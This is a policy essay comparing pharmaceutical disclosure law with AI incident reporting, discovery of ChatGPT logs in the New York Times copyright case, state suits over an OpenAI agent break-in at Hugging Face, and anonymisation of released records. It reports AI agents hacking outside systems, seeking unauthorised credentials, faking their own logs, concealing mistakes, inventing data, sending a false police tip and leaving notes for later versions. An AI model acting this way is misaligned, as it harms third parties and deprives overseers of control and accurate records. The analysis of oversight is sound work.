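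| Event | Duty to report in California | Duty to report in the EU | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | None, according to the state | Disputed; OpenAI notified the AI Office | OpenAI announced it |
| Posts on the German wiki | None | Probably none | Outside researchers published it |
| Visa forms and police tip | Probably none | Probably none | Anthropic told the agencies and the public |

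New York's law would not have changed these answers if it had been in force, because its definition is nearly the same as California's. All three events look like control incidents under the October guidance, but that guidance is voluntary.

The police tip also shows a weakness in any deadline that runs from discovery. Such a deadline gives a developer that monitors its models poorly more time than one that monitors them well. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. Anthropic was fairly prompt measured from discovery, but the police, who had the false tip for over two months, criticised the delay. The drug rules share this flaw. However, a patient in hospital is hard to overlook and a doctor usually knows which drugs she was taking, whereas the police had no way to tell that the tip came from a machine.

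None of the AI laws in the table requires the developer to warn the organisation whose systems its agents entered. A drug sponsor must alert every doctor running a trial of the drug, so that the doctors can protect other patients. Without such a rule, two AI developers have been slow to disclose breaches. When an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, the company waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

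### OpenAI's own rules

After the wiki report, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for disclosing such events. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared eleven days later, on 16 September, with reports on six incidents. Models had concealed mistakes, invented missing data, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, put files on public websites and passed messages between training environments that were supposed to be isolated.

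Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

1. A case that is ready for disclosure becomes public within six business days.
2. A case that needs a minor investigation becomes public within twelve.
3. A complex case, usually one involving another organisation, takes longer and has no fixed limit.

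Employees who think colleagues have wrongly withheld a case can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI says it will lean towards disclosure when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

On paper this is better than the state laws because it covers training and testing, doesn't require an injury, and produces public reports. But OpenAI can change it at will and can't be fined under it. The slowest track is for cases involving third parties, who have the most urgent need to know. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, eleven months before it was reported, though OpenAI may not have noticed it until long after it happened.

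Other developers have made looser promises. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others share information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities with one another but not with the public. New York imposed GSK's register by court order, so unlike the developers in all these arrangements, GSK could not drop it when it became inconvenient.

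### Why the public can't read the reports

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state before SB 53, proposed more openness than the law provided. It suggested a public registry of AI incidents, similar to the registries in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. The state built a confidential portal instead. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites both developers and the public to submit reports there, but the public can't read what others have sent.

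The reporting section, as reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. It also exempts developers' summaries of the risks of using their own models internally, and employees' whistleblower reports. New York has a similar exemption, and IRMI notes that a report stays exempt after the state passes it to another agency.

The public will get a yearly summary of "anonymized and aggregated" information instead of the reports themselves. California's first summary is due to the legislature and the governor on 1 January 2027. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It covers only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, so it could omit the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the year.

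There are good reasons for some secrecy. A full report on a break-in describes a weakness that other companies may not have fixed yet, and an attacker could use it as instructions. Secrecy also encourages candour, because a company that expects its report to be quoted in a legal complaint will have lawyers write it. Hoefer points out that a useful report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

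The security argument justifies a delay more than a permanent exemption. Security researchers routinely keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it and then publish. OpenAI released a technical account of the Hugging Face break-in within weeks, so developers can evidently write a version fit for the public. The state could publish each report after, say, 90 days, with dangerous details removed.

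Drug law offers a precedent for the argument about candour. Under FDA rules, a manufacturer's report of an adverse event is not an admission that the drug caused it, and the company can deny that it did. The company can still be sued, but the report is less useful against it. Aviation offers more protection. NASA collects reports from pilots, removes identifying details and publishes the accounts, and a pilot who reports promptly can avoid some penalties.

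American officials seem to favour the aviation approach. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article by the software company Emergent, reported in November that the Super Intelligence Force had advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for twelve months for companies that report incidents. A month earlier, the task force had been threatening consequences for companies that did not report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September GovAI brief by Zaheed Kara, also recommends testing such safe harbours. However, a temporary promise from agencies does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, who are the most likely to sue.

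AI incident reports are harder to anonymize than aviation reports. There are thousands of pilots, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. A summary saying that one developer's agents had broken into a hosting company would identify the developer to anyone who reads the news. California and New York, which withhold the company's name, will have to publish vague summaries or expose a developer. The FDA does not face this choice because it withholds the patient's name and publishes the drug's.

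### The developer decides what counts

Under all these rules, the developer decides whether an event is reportable. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff triage, investigate and fix a possible incident, then analyse whether it meets the criteria in the relevant laws and report it if they conclude that it does.

Drug companies also apply their reporting definitions themselves, and sometimes misapply them, as when suicidal acts in Study 329 were filed under milder headings. But "hospital stay" leaves little room for interpretation, and the patient, her doctor and the hospital each have their own record of it. Deciding whether an incident "materially increased catastrophic risk" requires a forecast, about which two honest engineers could disagree, and only the company can open the incident log that contains the evidence.

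In the invented incident 212, model M recommended tarvoxine for teenagers. If a girl took the drug on that advice and ended up in hospital, the manufacturer would have to report the case to the FDA once it heard of it, even if it doubted that the drug was to blame. The developer would not have to report it to California, because it did not lose control of the model and harm to one patient does not count as a catastrophe. Under the EU code, the developer might have fifteen days to report serious harm to health, if the model is powerful enough to be covered and the developer accepts that the model's answer led to the harm.

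Enforcement doesn't make up for this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, is more hopeful and treats the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. That depends on the state receiving reports, and because the year's major incidents never triggered the law, it has gathered very little evidence.

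GovAI recommends extending the duty to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, the settings from which the agents escaped in 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) similarly defines an incident to include events that could have caused harm but did not. Near-miss reports are worth having, but whether an event "could have" caused harm is a matter of judgement, so developers could dispute it just as they can dispute what "materially increased" means.

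A list of specific events would leave less to argue about, as the drug rules do with hospital stays. A developer could have to report whenever one of its agents entered an outside system without permission, obtained credentials that nobody had given it, or altered the record of its own actions. Each of these can be verified from logs. The break-in would have been reportable on the day OpenAI confirmed it. The visa forms and the wiki posts would need another item on the list, such as submitting material to an outside organisation without instructions.

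Such a list would produce a large volume of reports. The FDA's 160 cancer reports show what happens when companies send everything, and AI incidents are harder to count because they have no natural unit. A drug report covers one patient, but 17,000 posts by many agents on one wiki could be one incident or thousands. Drug law manages the volume by requiring companies to report serious and unexpected events promptly and the rest in batches. AI developers could do the same, publishing a quarterly table of minor events counted by cause rather than by message.

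State officials may not need new legislation to start. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* allows New York's office to consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, including requirements for information after an incident. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal standard, even a guidance document, if it is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that chose to comply that way would break California law if it fell short of the federal standard. The voluntary October guidance could therefore become binding on developers that opted in, though a company would need a reason to accept a wider duty than the state's.

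Any of these rules would still depend on the developer knowing what its model did. The October guidance asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and preserve evidence, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data they must keep. Neither helps when a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download and the model runs on somebody else's computer, because the developer can't observe what goes wrong, as Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They want the reporting duty to cover the businesses that build and run agents as well. The FDA's system has been similarly broad for decades, taking reports from patients, doctors, pharmacists and manufacturers, and most drug reactions still go unreported.

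## Subpoenas and court orders for AI logs

Incident-reporting laws let the developer decide what to report, but in a lawsuit or state investigation, someone else requests the records and a judge can decide how much the developer must hand over. News publishers suing OpenAI in New York have obtained 108 million ChatGPT conversations, and several states began seeking the company's incident records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

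### Chats that users had deleted

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI products. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) recounts that a dozen similar cases joined it in April 2025 before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence.

The publishers say that ChatGPT repeats their articles to its users. The best record of what users received is OpenAI's output log, but OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. In January 2025 Wang refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not said whether it would take either step without an order, and the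 publishers had told Wang that the volume of deleted chats was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore required OpenAI to keep separately all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, including chats that a privacy law might require it to erase.

Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have been infringing copyright. People also delete chats about their health, marriages and job searches, so a deletion is weak evidence that any one user infringed. The inference matters more for the statistics, because if infringers delete chats more often than other people, the surviving logs will make copying look rarer than it was.

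The duty lasted about four and a half months. In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that released OpenAI from saving newly deleted chats after 26 September. The company still had to keep the chats it had already saved, and to continue saving chats from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had flagged.

### From 1.4 billion chats to 20 million

OpenAI also held tens of billions of chats that nobody had deleted. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion of them in May 2025. In July the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to produce a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.

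OpenAI drew the sample at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. It left out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise accounts, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025), a law firm's bulletin. The sample therefore could not be used to test Stein's inference about people who delete their chats.

To justify its approach to sampling, OpenAI had relied on Cochran's formula, which a judge had used in a suit by music publishers against Anthropic. The formula gives the sample size *n* needed to estimate a proportion:

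n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here *p* is the expected proportion, *e* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Estimating something that happens in half of all chats to within one percentage point takes only 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² = 9,604 chats, far fewer than 20 million. But word-for-word copying is rare, and estimating rare events takes far larger samples. If it happened once in a million chats, a sample of 20 million would contain about 20 cases, and chance could easily make that 11 or 29. A sample of 120 million would contain about 120, with a likely range of 99 to 141. The larger sample would cut the margin of error from 44 percent of the estimate to 18 percent.

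In October 2025 OpenAI offered instead to search the 20 million chats itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. The publishers went back to Wang the next day. On 7 November she ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, noting in her *Order* that the judge in Anthropic's case had required it to produce all of its own five-million sample. She later refused to reconsider.

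OpenAI then appealed to Stein. In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99 percent of the chats had nothing to do with the claims that ChatGPT's output infringed, and said the publishers conceded this. By that figure, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million chats were relevant, and the rest belonged to people with no part in the case. OpenAI said a search would give the publishers what they needed with much less intrusion on privacy.

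Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. As the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports, he found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. She had counted three safeguards: the cut from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. A legal blog, Data Privacy and Security Insider, explains how he dealt with OpenAI's other arguments:

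- **Relevance.** Chats that reproduce no article could still bear on OpenAI's own defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without a licence.
- **Burden.** OpenAI had cited no authority that obliges a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.
- **Privacy.** OpenAI relied on an earlier case about secretly recorded wiretaps. Stein replied that ChatGPT users had given their words to the company voluntarily and that nobody disputed its right to keep them.

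The privacy answer is the least satisfying of these, since someone who types a medical question into a chatbot has not agreed to show it to a newspaper's lawyers. On relevance, the later briefs supported Stein. In September 2026 OpenAI asked him to rule in its favour without a trial. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million chats, a rate of 0.00012 percent. That rate depends on the millions of chats that OpenAI had called irrelevant, because they are in the denominator. OpenAI could have calculated the rate alone under its October plan, but the publishers could not have checked it. With the full sample, the experts for the *Times* and the Daily News papers got 0.00011 percent, according to the same brief.

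Both sides now accept that verbatim copying is rare, but they disagree about what follows. OpenAI stresses the low percentage. If its figure held across 30 billion stored chats, they would include about 36,000 copies, and a publisher might reasonably stress that total.

### Eighty-eight million more

Belanger's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026), published the day after Stein's ruling, reports that the publishers were already seeking sanctions against OpenAI and access to deleted chats in addition to the 20 million logs. On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, which Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe as "recently discovered". According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these chats date from before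 OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. They could show how ChatGPT behaved without the filter.

The two productions totaled 108 million chats. The two sides' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged cases of verbatim copying in them, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. That is a lower rate than 24 in 20 million, although the counts may use different definitions of a match. OpenAI's expert concluded that the user would have known where the text came from in 63 of the 68 cases.

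The publishers' most serious accusation is that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. They asked for sanctions on 9 July 2026, after a second deposition of an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco. Wang had ordered him to testify again because he was unprepared the first time and OpenAI had obstructed the questioning, according to the passages quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). In the motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI already had a store of searchable, de-identified logs when it led them and the court to accept the sample of 20 million logs. CADE's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* also reports their claim that the company deleted billions of chats or made them unsearchable. They want OpenAI to pay their legal fees and the court to make a finding about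 the logs in their favour. The motion was still undecided on 4 September.

It is hard to get a judge to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. Under the federal rules, a judge who finds that a party failed to take reasonable steps to save the records can order measures to repair the damage. But the judge can presume the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to keep them from its opponent, and a routine deletion schedule is not enough to show that intent.

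If the accusation is true, Wang spent much of 2025 weighing burdens that OpenAI had overstated. Kaiser's lawyers in the gabapentin case could read a protocol as soon as Pfizer produced it, but a judge deciding whether billions of chats are searchable depends on the company's engineers.

### How an assistant builds an answer from the web

The publishers also object to what ChatGPT does when it searches the web. OpenAI added this feature, called Browse, in early 2023 because the model previously had no information about events after its training data ended. The steps below combine the account in OpenAI's brief with common retrieval methods.

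| Step | What the system does | What nobody can recover if the log omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Rewrites the user's question as one or more searches | The words it searched for, which may differ the next time |
| Search results | Gets a ranked list of links and short snippets from a search engine | The list as it stood that day, including the pages the system passed over |
| Fetch | Requests the pages that look useful | The version of each page it received |
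| Ranking | Cuts the pages into passages and scores each against the question | Why one passage got through and another did not |
| Passages | Places the best passages in the model's prompt | What the model read before it answered |
| Citation | Writes the answer and attaches links | Which passage supports which sentence |

In OpenAI's example of the query step, a user asks when MoMA, the New York art museum, opens that day. The system adds the city and the date, and searches for "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026". Browse sends queries to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. After fetching a page, it picks out a limited excerpt, which the user never sees. It also caps the number of words from any one source that can appear in the answer.

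Ranking is the least visible step. Many systems use a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare the question *a* with each passage *b*:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Return to the invented log entry of 14 October 2026, in which a business customer's assistant searched for evidence on tarvoxine in depressed teenagers. Say the question's list is (0.6, 0.8), and the system keeps the two best passages:

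| Passage | List | Similarity | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's product page | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | Yes |
| Magazine article | (0, 1) | 0.80 | Yes |
| Results table in the trial registry | (1, 0) | 0.60 | No |

The registry table could score badly only because it uses statistical terms, while the product page repeats the words people use in their questions. The assistant would then fetch the failed trial but never show it to the model.

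Nobody could tell from the output log alone that this had happened. The answer would be the same if the search had missed the registry record altogether, or if the model had read the failed trial and left it out. The first two explanations call for changes to the search software, and the third for changes to the model. A lawyer trying to prove that the developer knew about the problem would want to know which it was.

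### Copies that leave no trace

In the New York case, the publishers divide the alleged copying into stages. Two of these are "grounding", which means copying articles to answer a question, and the outputs that users see. The publishers have asked Stein to rule on those two stages against Microsoft only. They say the claims against OpenAI are not ready for a ruling until the court decides the sanctions motion, so the dispute over logs is delaying part of the case.

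OpenAI argues that Browse takes facts, which nobody owns, from articles and puts them in new words. It also claims an implied licence. In March 2023 it announced the name its browsing software uses when visiting websites and explained how to block it with robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may fetch. The *Times* took nearly a year to block it, and OpenAI treats the delay as consent. In a brief of 23 October, the publishers replied that neither training nor retrieval is fair use and that they granted no such licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It thinks that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government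 included, against New York Times* (2026).

All of these arguments require retrieval records. The implied licence could cover only copies made before a publisher blocked the software, so the date of each fetch matters. The fair-use argument depends partly on how much of an article reached the model and how much of that reached the user.

OpenAI says that in more than 96 percent of the alleged Browse copies, it received only a snippet from Bing and never contacted the publisher's site. When software does fetch a page, the publisher's server usually records the time and the visitor's declared name, but not the question that prompted the visit. The server would have no record of the copies that came through Bing, so only OpenAI and Microsoft could have evidence of them. Without those companies' logs, the publishers could not count these copies.

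No public order in the case appears to treat retrieval logs as a separate category. The orders of May 2025, November 2025 and March 2026 all concern output logs. Some retrieval records must have changed hands anyway, since OpenAI could not have calculated the 96 percent without them. Stein has not yet ruled on fair use. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to Hendrix.

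Retrieval logs would matter in other kinds of lawsuit too. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person needs to know whether the accusation came from a web page or from the model. A parent who relied on the tarvoxine answer would want the retrieved passages, to show what the assistant left out. Running the search again would not answer either question, because the search index, the pages and often the model will have changed.

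### Twenty-five years or six months

Drug companies could not claim that old trial records had expired, because regulators require them to keep the records for a long time. The retention rules for AI logs are much weaker.

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Master file of a clinical trial, EU | 25 years after the trial ends |
| Drug trial records, US | 2 years after the FDA approves the drug, or after the sponsor stops testing it and tells the agency |
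| Technical documentation of a high-risk AI system, EU | 10 years after the system goes on sale |
| Automatic logs of a high-risk AI system, EU | 6 months |
| Chatbot and retrieval logs, US | No general rule |

The required retention period for US trial records can be short, but for a drug that reaches the market it starts only at approval, and companies that expect lawsuits keep records much longer. The reanalysis of Study 329 used case report forms that were more than fifteen years old.

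The AI Act's six-month retention requirement applies to logs controlled by the company that sells or uses the system, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change the retention period. The requirement covers only high-risk uses, so it does not apply to an ordinary chatbot that searches the web. EU legislators have moved to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.

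Keeping logs for six months would be too short for most lawsuits. Wang's preservation order came 17 months after the *Times* sued, and the disputed conduct went back years before that. The American duty to preserve records for a foreseeable suit protects people who already know they have a claim. A patient who learns a year later that an assistant misled her would be too late to get the logs, unless someone else's earlier lawsuit had caused them to be preserved.

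Privacy is a better reason for the short retention periods than storage costs, which are too low to explain them. If a service ran a billion searches a week and stored 50 kilobytes of retrieved text for each, six months of logs would fill 1,300 terabytes and cost about $33,000 a month to store, at about $25 a terabyte. The privacy risk is that a log kept for 25 years can leak at any time in those years. However, much of a retrieval log consists of public web pages. A developer could keep the addresses, scores and passages for several years and delete the account details much sooner, although the search queries would still need care.

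### Fifteen attorneys general and a subpoena

A state attorney general can demand records to decide whether to sue, whereas a private plaintiff must survive a motion to dismiss before demanding them.

On 3 August 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other attorneys general wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. They listed eleven categories of material to preserve, including everything on earlier intrusions, staff complaints about testing, and notes that an agent had reportedly left for later versions of itself. They warned that failing to preserve this material could lead to court sanctions, and asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. The letter set no deadline and did not require OpenAI to produce any documents. It served to put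 OpenAI on notice, so that the company could not later describe a deletion as routine.

Alabama followed on 20 August with an order to produce records by 14 September. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, issued under the state's law on deceptive trade practices, makes sixteen requests. Four features would suit almost any demand for AI logs:

- It covers other incidents of unauthorised access by OpenAI's models as well as the July break-in, so the company cannot confine its answer to the event that everyone knows about.
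- For any relevant document that no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why.
- OpenAI must list anything it withholds as privileged.
- An employee must swear that the search was complete and that nobody has concealed or altered anything.

The subpoena also covers the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Alabama's attorney general had signed the August letter demanding that OpenAI protect whistleblowers. Investigators have good reason to want these witnesses, but employees may be less willing to complain in writing if doing so puts them on a list their employer compiles.

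Even a complete answer could include authentic logs with false entries, because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Hugging Face's own record of the attack, which contains more than 17,000 actions, is the obvious check on those logs, but an incident that stays inside OpenAI's computers has no such outside record.

### The 80 incidents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards while testing models it knew were dangerous. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI then refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered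 subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling.

OpenAI rejects that account. Its spokesman, quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the break-in, citing detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had found.

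Both accounts may be partly right. OpenAI has published more about the Hugging Face break-in than most companies publish about an accident, but the complaint concerns incidents the public has not heard of. OpenAI's first reports under its own framework, in September, covered six cases, while the state says the company counted more than 80. The two numbers may be based on different definitions, and some of the 80 may be trivial. Bonta has a total but says he has no list of the incidents like the list of antidepressant trials that researchers got from the FDA's files.

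The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the return of money and profits, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most $200,000. They could be far larger if each misleading statement counted as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

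### What a settlement could require

Like New York's 2004 suit against GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over Paxil, California's suit relies on a general ban on deceptive business practices. New York started with stronger evidence because it already had the company's internal memo and knew which trials GSK had left unpublished. California must still obtain much of its evidence from OpenAI. A settlement as quick as GSK's might end the case before the state saw the full list of incidents, so the terms would have to require OpenAI to provide it.

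| GSK's terms in 2004 | An equivalent for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Post summaries of all studies completed since the merger that formed the company | Publish an entry for every loss of control since a fixed date, including the 80 or more already counted |
| Post later studies within ten months of completion | Publish a short entry within 30 days and a fuller one within 90 |
| Count a study as complete on the last patient's last observation | Start the clock when a monitor, an employee or an outsider first flags the event |
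| Advertise the register in seven medical journals | Notify every affected organisation and link the register from each model's documentation |

An equivalent settlement with OpenAI should also fix the weaknesses of GSK's. GSK wrote its own summaries, so an outside monitor should be able to compare OpenAI's register with its internal incident log and publish how many incidents were left out. GSK's confidentiality agreements with partners could delay a posting, but OpenAI's should not be allowed to delay warning an organisation whose systems an agent has entered. The settlement would also need one clause that GSK's did not, requiring OpenAI to keep the activity and retrieval logs behind each entry for perhaps five years so that the monitor has records to check.

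OpenAI already has a framework and a procedure for publishing incidents, so the extra work would be modest. It would probably object more to the legal risk, since each entry could help the next plaintiff. Settlements usually state that the company admits no wrongdoing, but that would not stop anyone else from suing. OpenAI could also argue, as its spokesman did in November, that other labs have the same problem. That would be a fair objection to a register that covers only one company, and GSK's register had the same weakness.

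## Protecting patients and chatbot users when records are released

A monitor who compared a register of OpenAI's incidents with the underlying logs might have to read users' private conversations. Drug regulators faced a similar problem when they began to publish trial reports, because those reports describe patients. The regulators adopted a numerical test of how easily a reader could identify one person. The test suits tables of patients but is harder to apply to chat logs, which are free text.

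### A group of eleven

Before the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes a trial report, the company that wrote it must anonymise it. Direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, point to one person and have almost no scientific value, so the company deletes them. Quasi-identifiers, such as age, sex, country and the dates of clinic visits, identify someone only in combination, and researchers need many of them. Under the agency's 2016 guidance, a detail counts as an identifier only if it is stable over time, differs between people and could be known to an outsider. A patient's year of birth meets all three criteria, whereas a blood pressure reading changes daily and few outsiders would know it.

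Patients with the same quasi-identifiers form a group. If an outsider knows that a 13-year-old girl from Vermont took part and the report lists four such girls, the chance of picking the right one is one in four:

risk = 1 ÷ number of patients in the group

For public release, the EMA advises companies to use the re-identification risk of the most exposed patient and suggests a limit of 0.09. The usual working rule is that each patient must look the same as at least ten others, which makes the risk 1 in 11, or about 0.09. Because 1 in 11 is slightly above 0.09, a strict reading would require groups of 12. Statisticians call this approach k-anonymity, where k is the size of the smallest group.

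Suppose 24 of the teenagers in the tarvoxine trial come from two small states:

| Sex, age, state | Patients | Risk as recorded | Risk with ages 12–14 and 15–17, no state | Risk with sex only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 13, Vermont | 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Girl, 14, Maine | 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Girl, 16, Maine | 7 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Boy, 14, Vermont | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Boy, 15, Maine | 9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

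Removing the states and widening the age ranges still leaves two boys in a group of their own. The table passes only when the company removes age, which leaves one group of 13 girls and another of 11 boys. Nobody can then check whether the drug worked worse in younger patients. Dates are easier. The company can move all of one patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the gap between the first pill and the hospital stay. Each patient needs a different shift, because otherwise a reader who worked out one would know them all.

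Group size doesn't protect a secret that everyone in the group shares. If all 11 boys reported suicidal thoughts, a neighbour who knew that a particular boy took part would learn that he had reported them, without knowing which row was his. Stricter formulas require variety within each group, but the EMA advised against them because they would limit what researchers could infer from the data.

At first, companies rarely calculated the risk that patients could be identified from published reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* covers 29 products that were neither generics nor drugs for rare diseases. For 26 of them, the company described the risk only in words such as "low", and for 28 it relied on redaction alone. According to the agency's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance on the implementation’*, it has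 since given more guidance on altering data instead of redacting it and has made a standard report form mandatory. For a trial of 30 people with a rare disease, there may still be no way to publish useful data while adequately protecting patients' identities, which is one reason to let approved researchers see the data under conditions instead.

### Why conversations fail the test

A conversation has no columns, so nobody can list its quasi-identifiers in advance or count the people who share them. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her son's antidepressant, a problem at the veterinary clinic where she works, and the school in her town. Say 1 American adult in 50 fits the first detail, 1 in 2,000 the second and 1 in 1,000 the third. If the details are independent, the number of the country's 260 million adults who fit all three is:

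260,000,000 ÷ (50 × 2,000 × 1,000) = 2.6

A program that looks for names would flag none of the three details. They may also come from three chats on different days, so a log that links each person's chats reveals much more than one that doesn't.

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users for research, with a number in place of each username. Two *New York Times* reporters soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia, who had searched for local landscapers and for people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but copies had already spread. OpenAI cited the case in a December 2025 brief against the *Times*, which was seeking 20 million ChatGPT conversations (OpenAI, 2025).

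Identifying people from released records took reporters' time in 2006, but a language model with web search can now do it cheaply. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a published work and matched 6 of them to the work. Some of the matched works were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

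In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed identifying details from the profiles, the agent named 226 users (67 percent) correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

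Masking names and similar details doesn't help much. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people's public details, so they knew whom each one described. They ran Presidio, a widely used program for masking names, places and similar items, on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one AI system had already identified. At least one system still identified the person in 85.3 percent of them. Replacing identifying details with false ones worked better, but some systems dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. Removing web access, as a secure reading room does, also helps, but three models still named 15 to 28 percent of the 822 people from memory.

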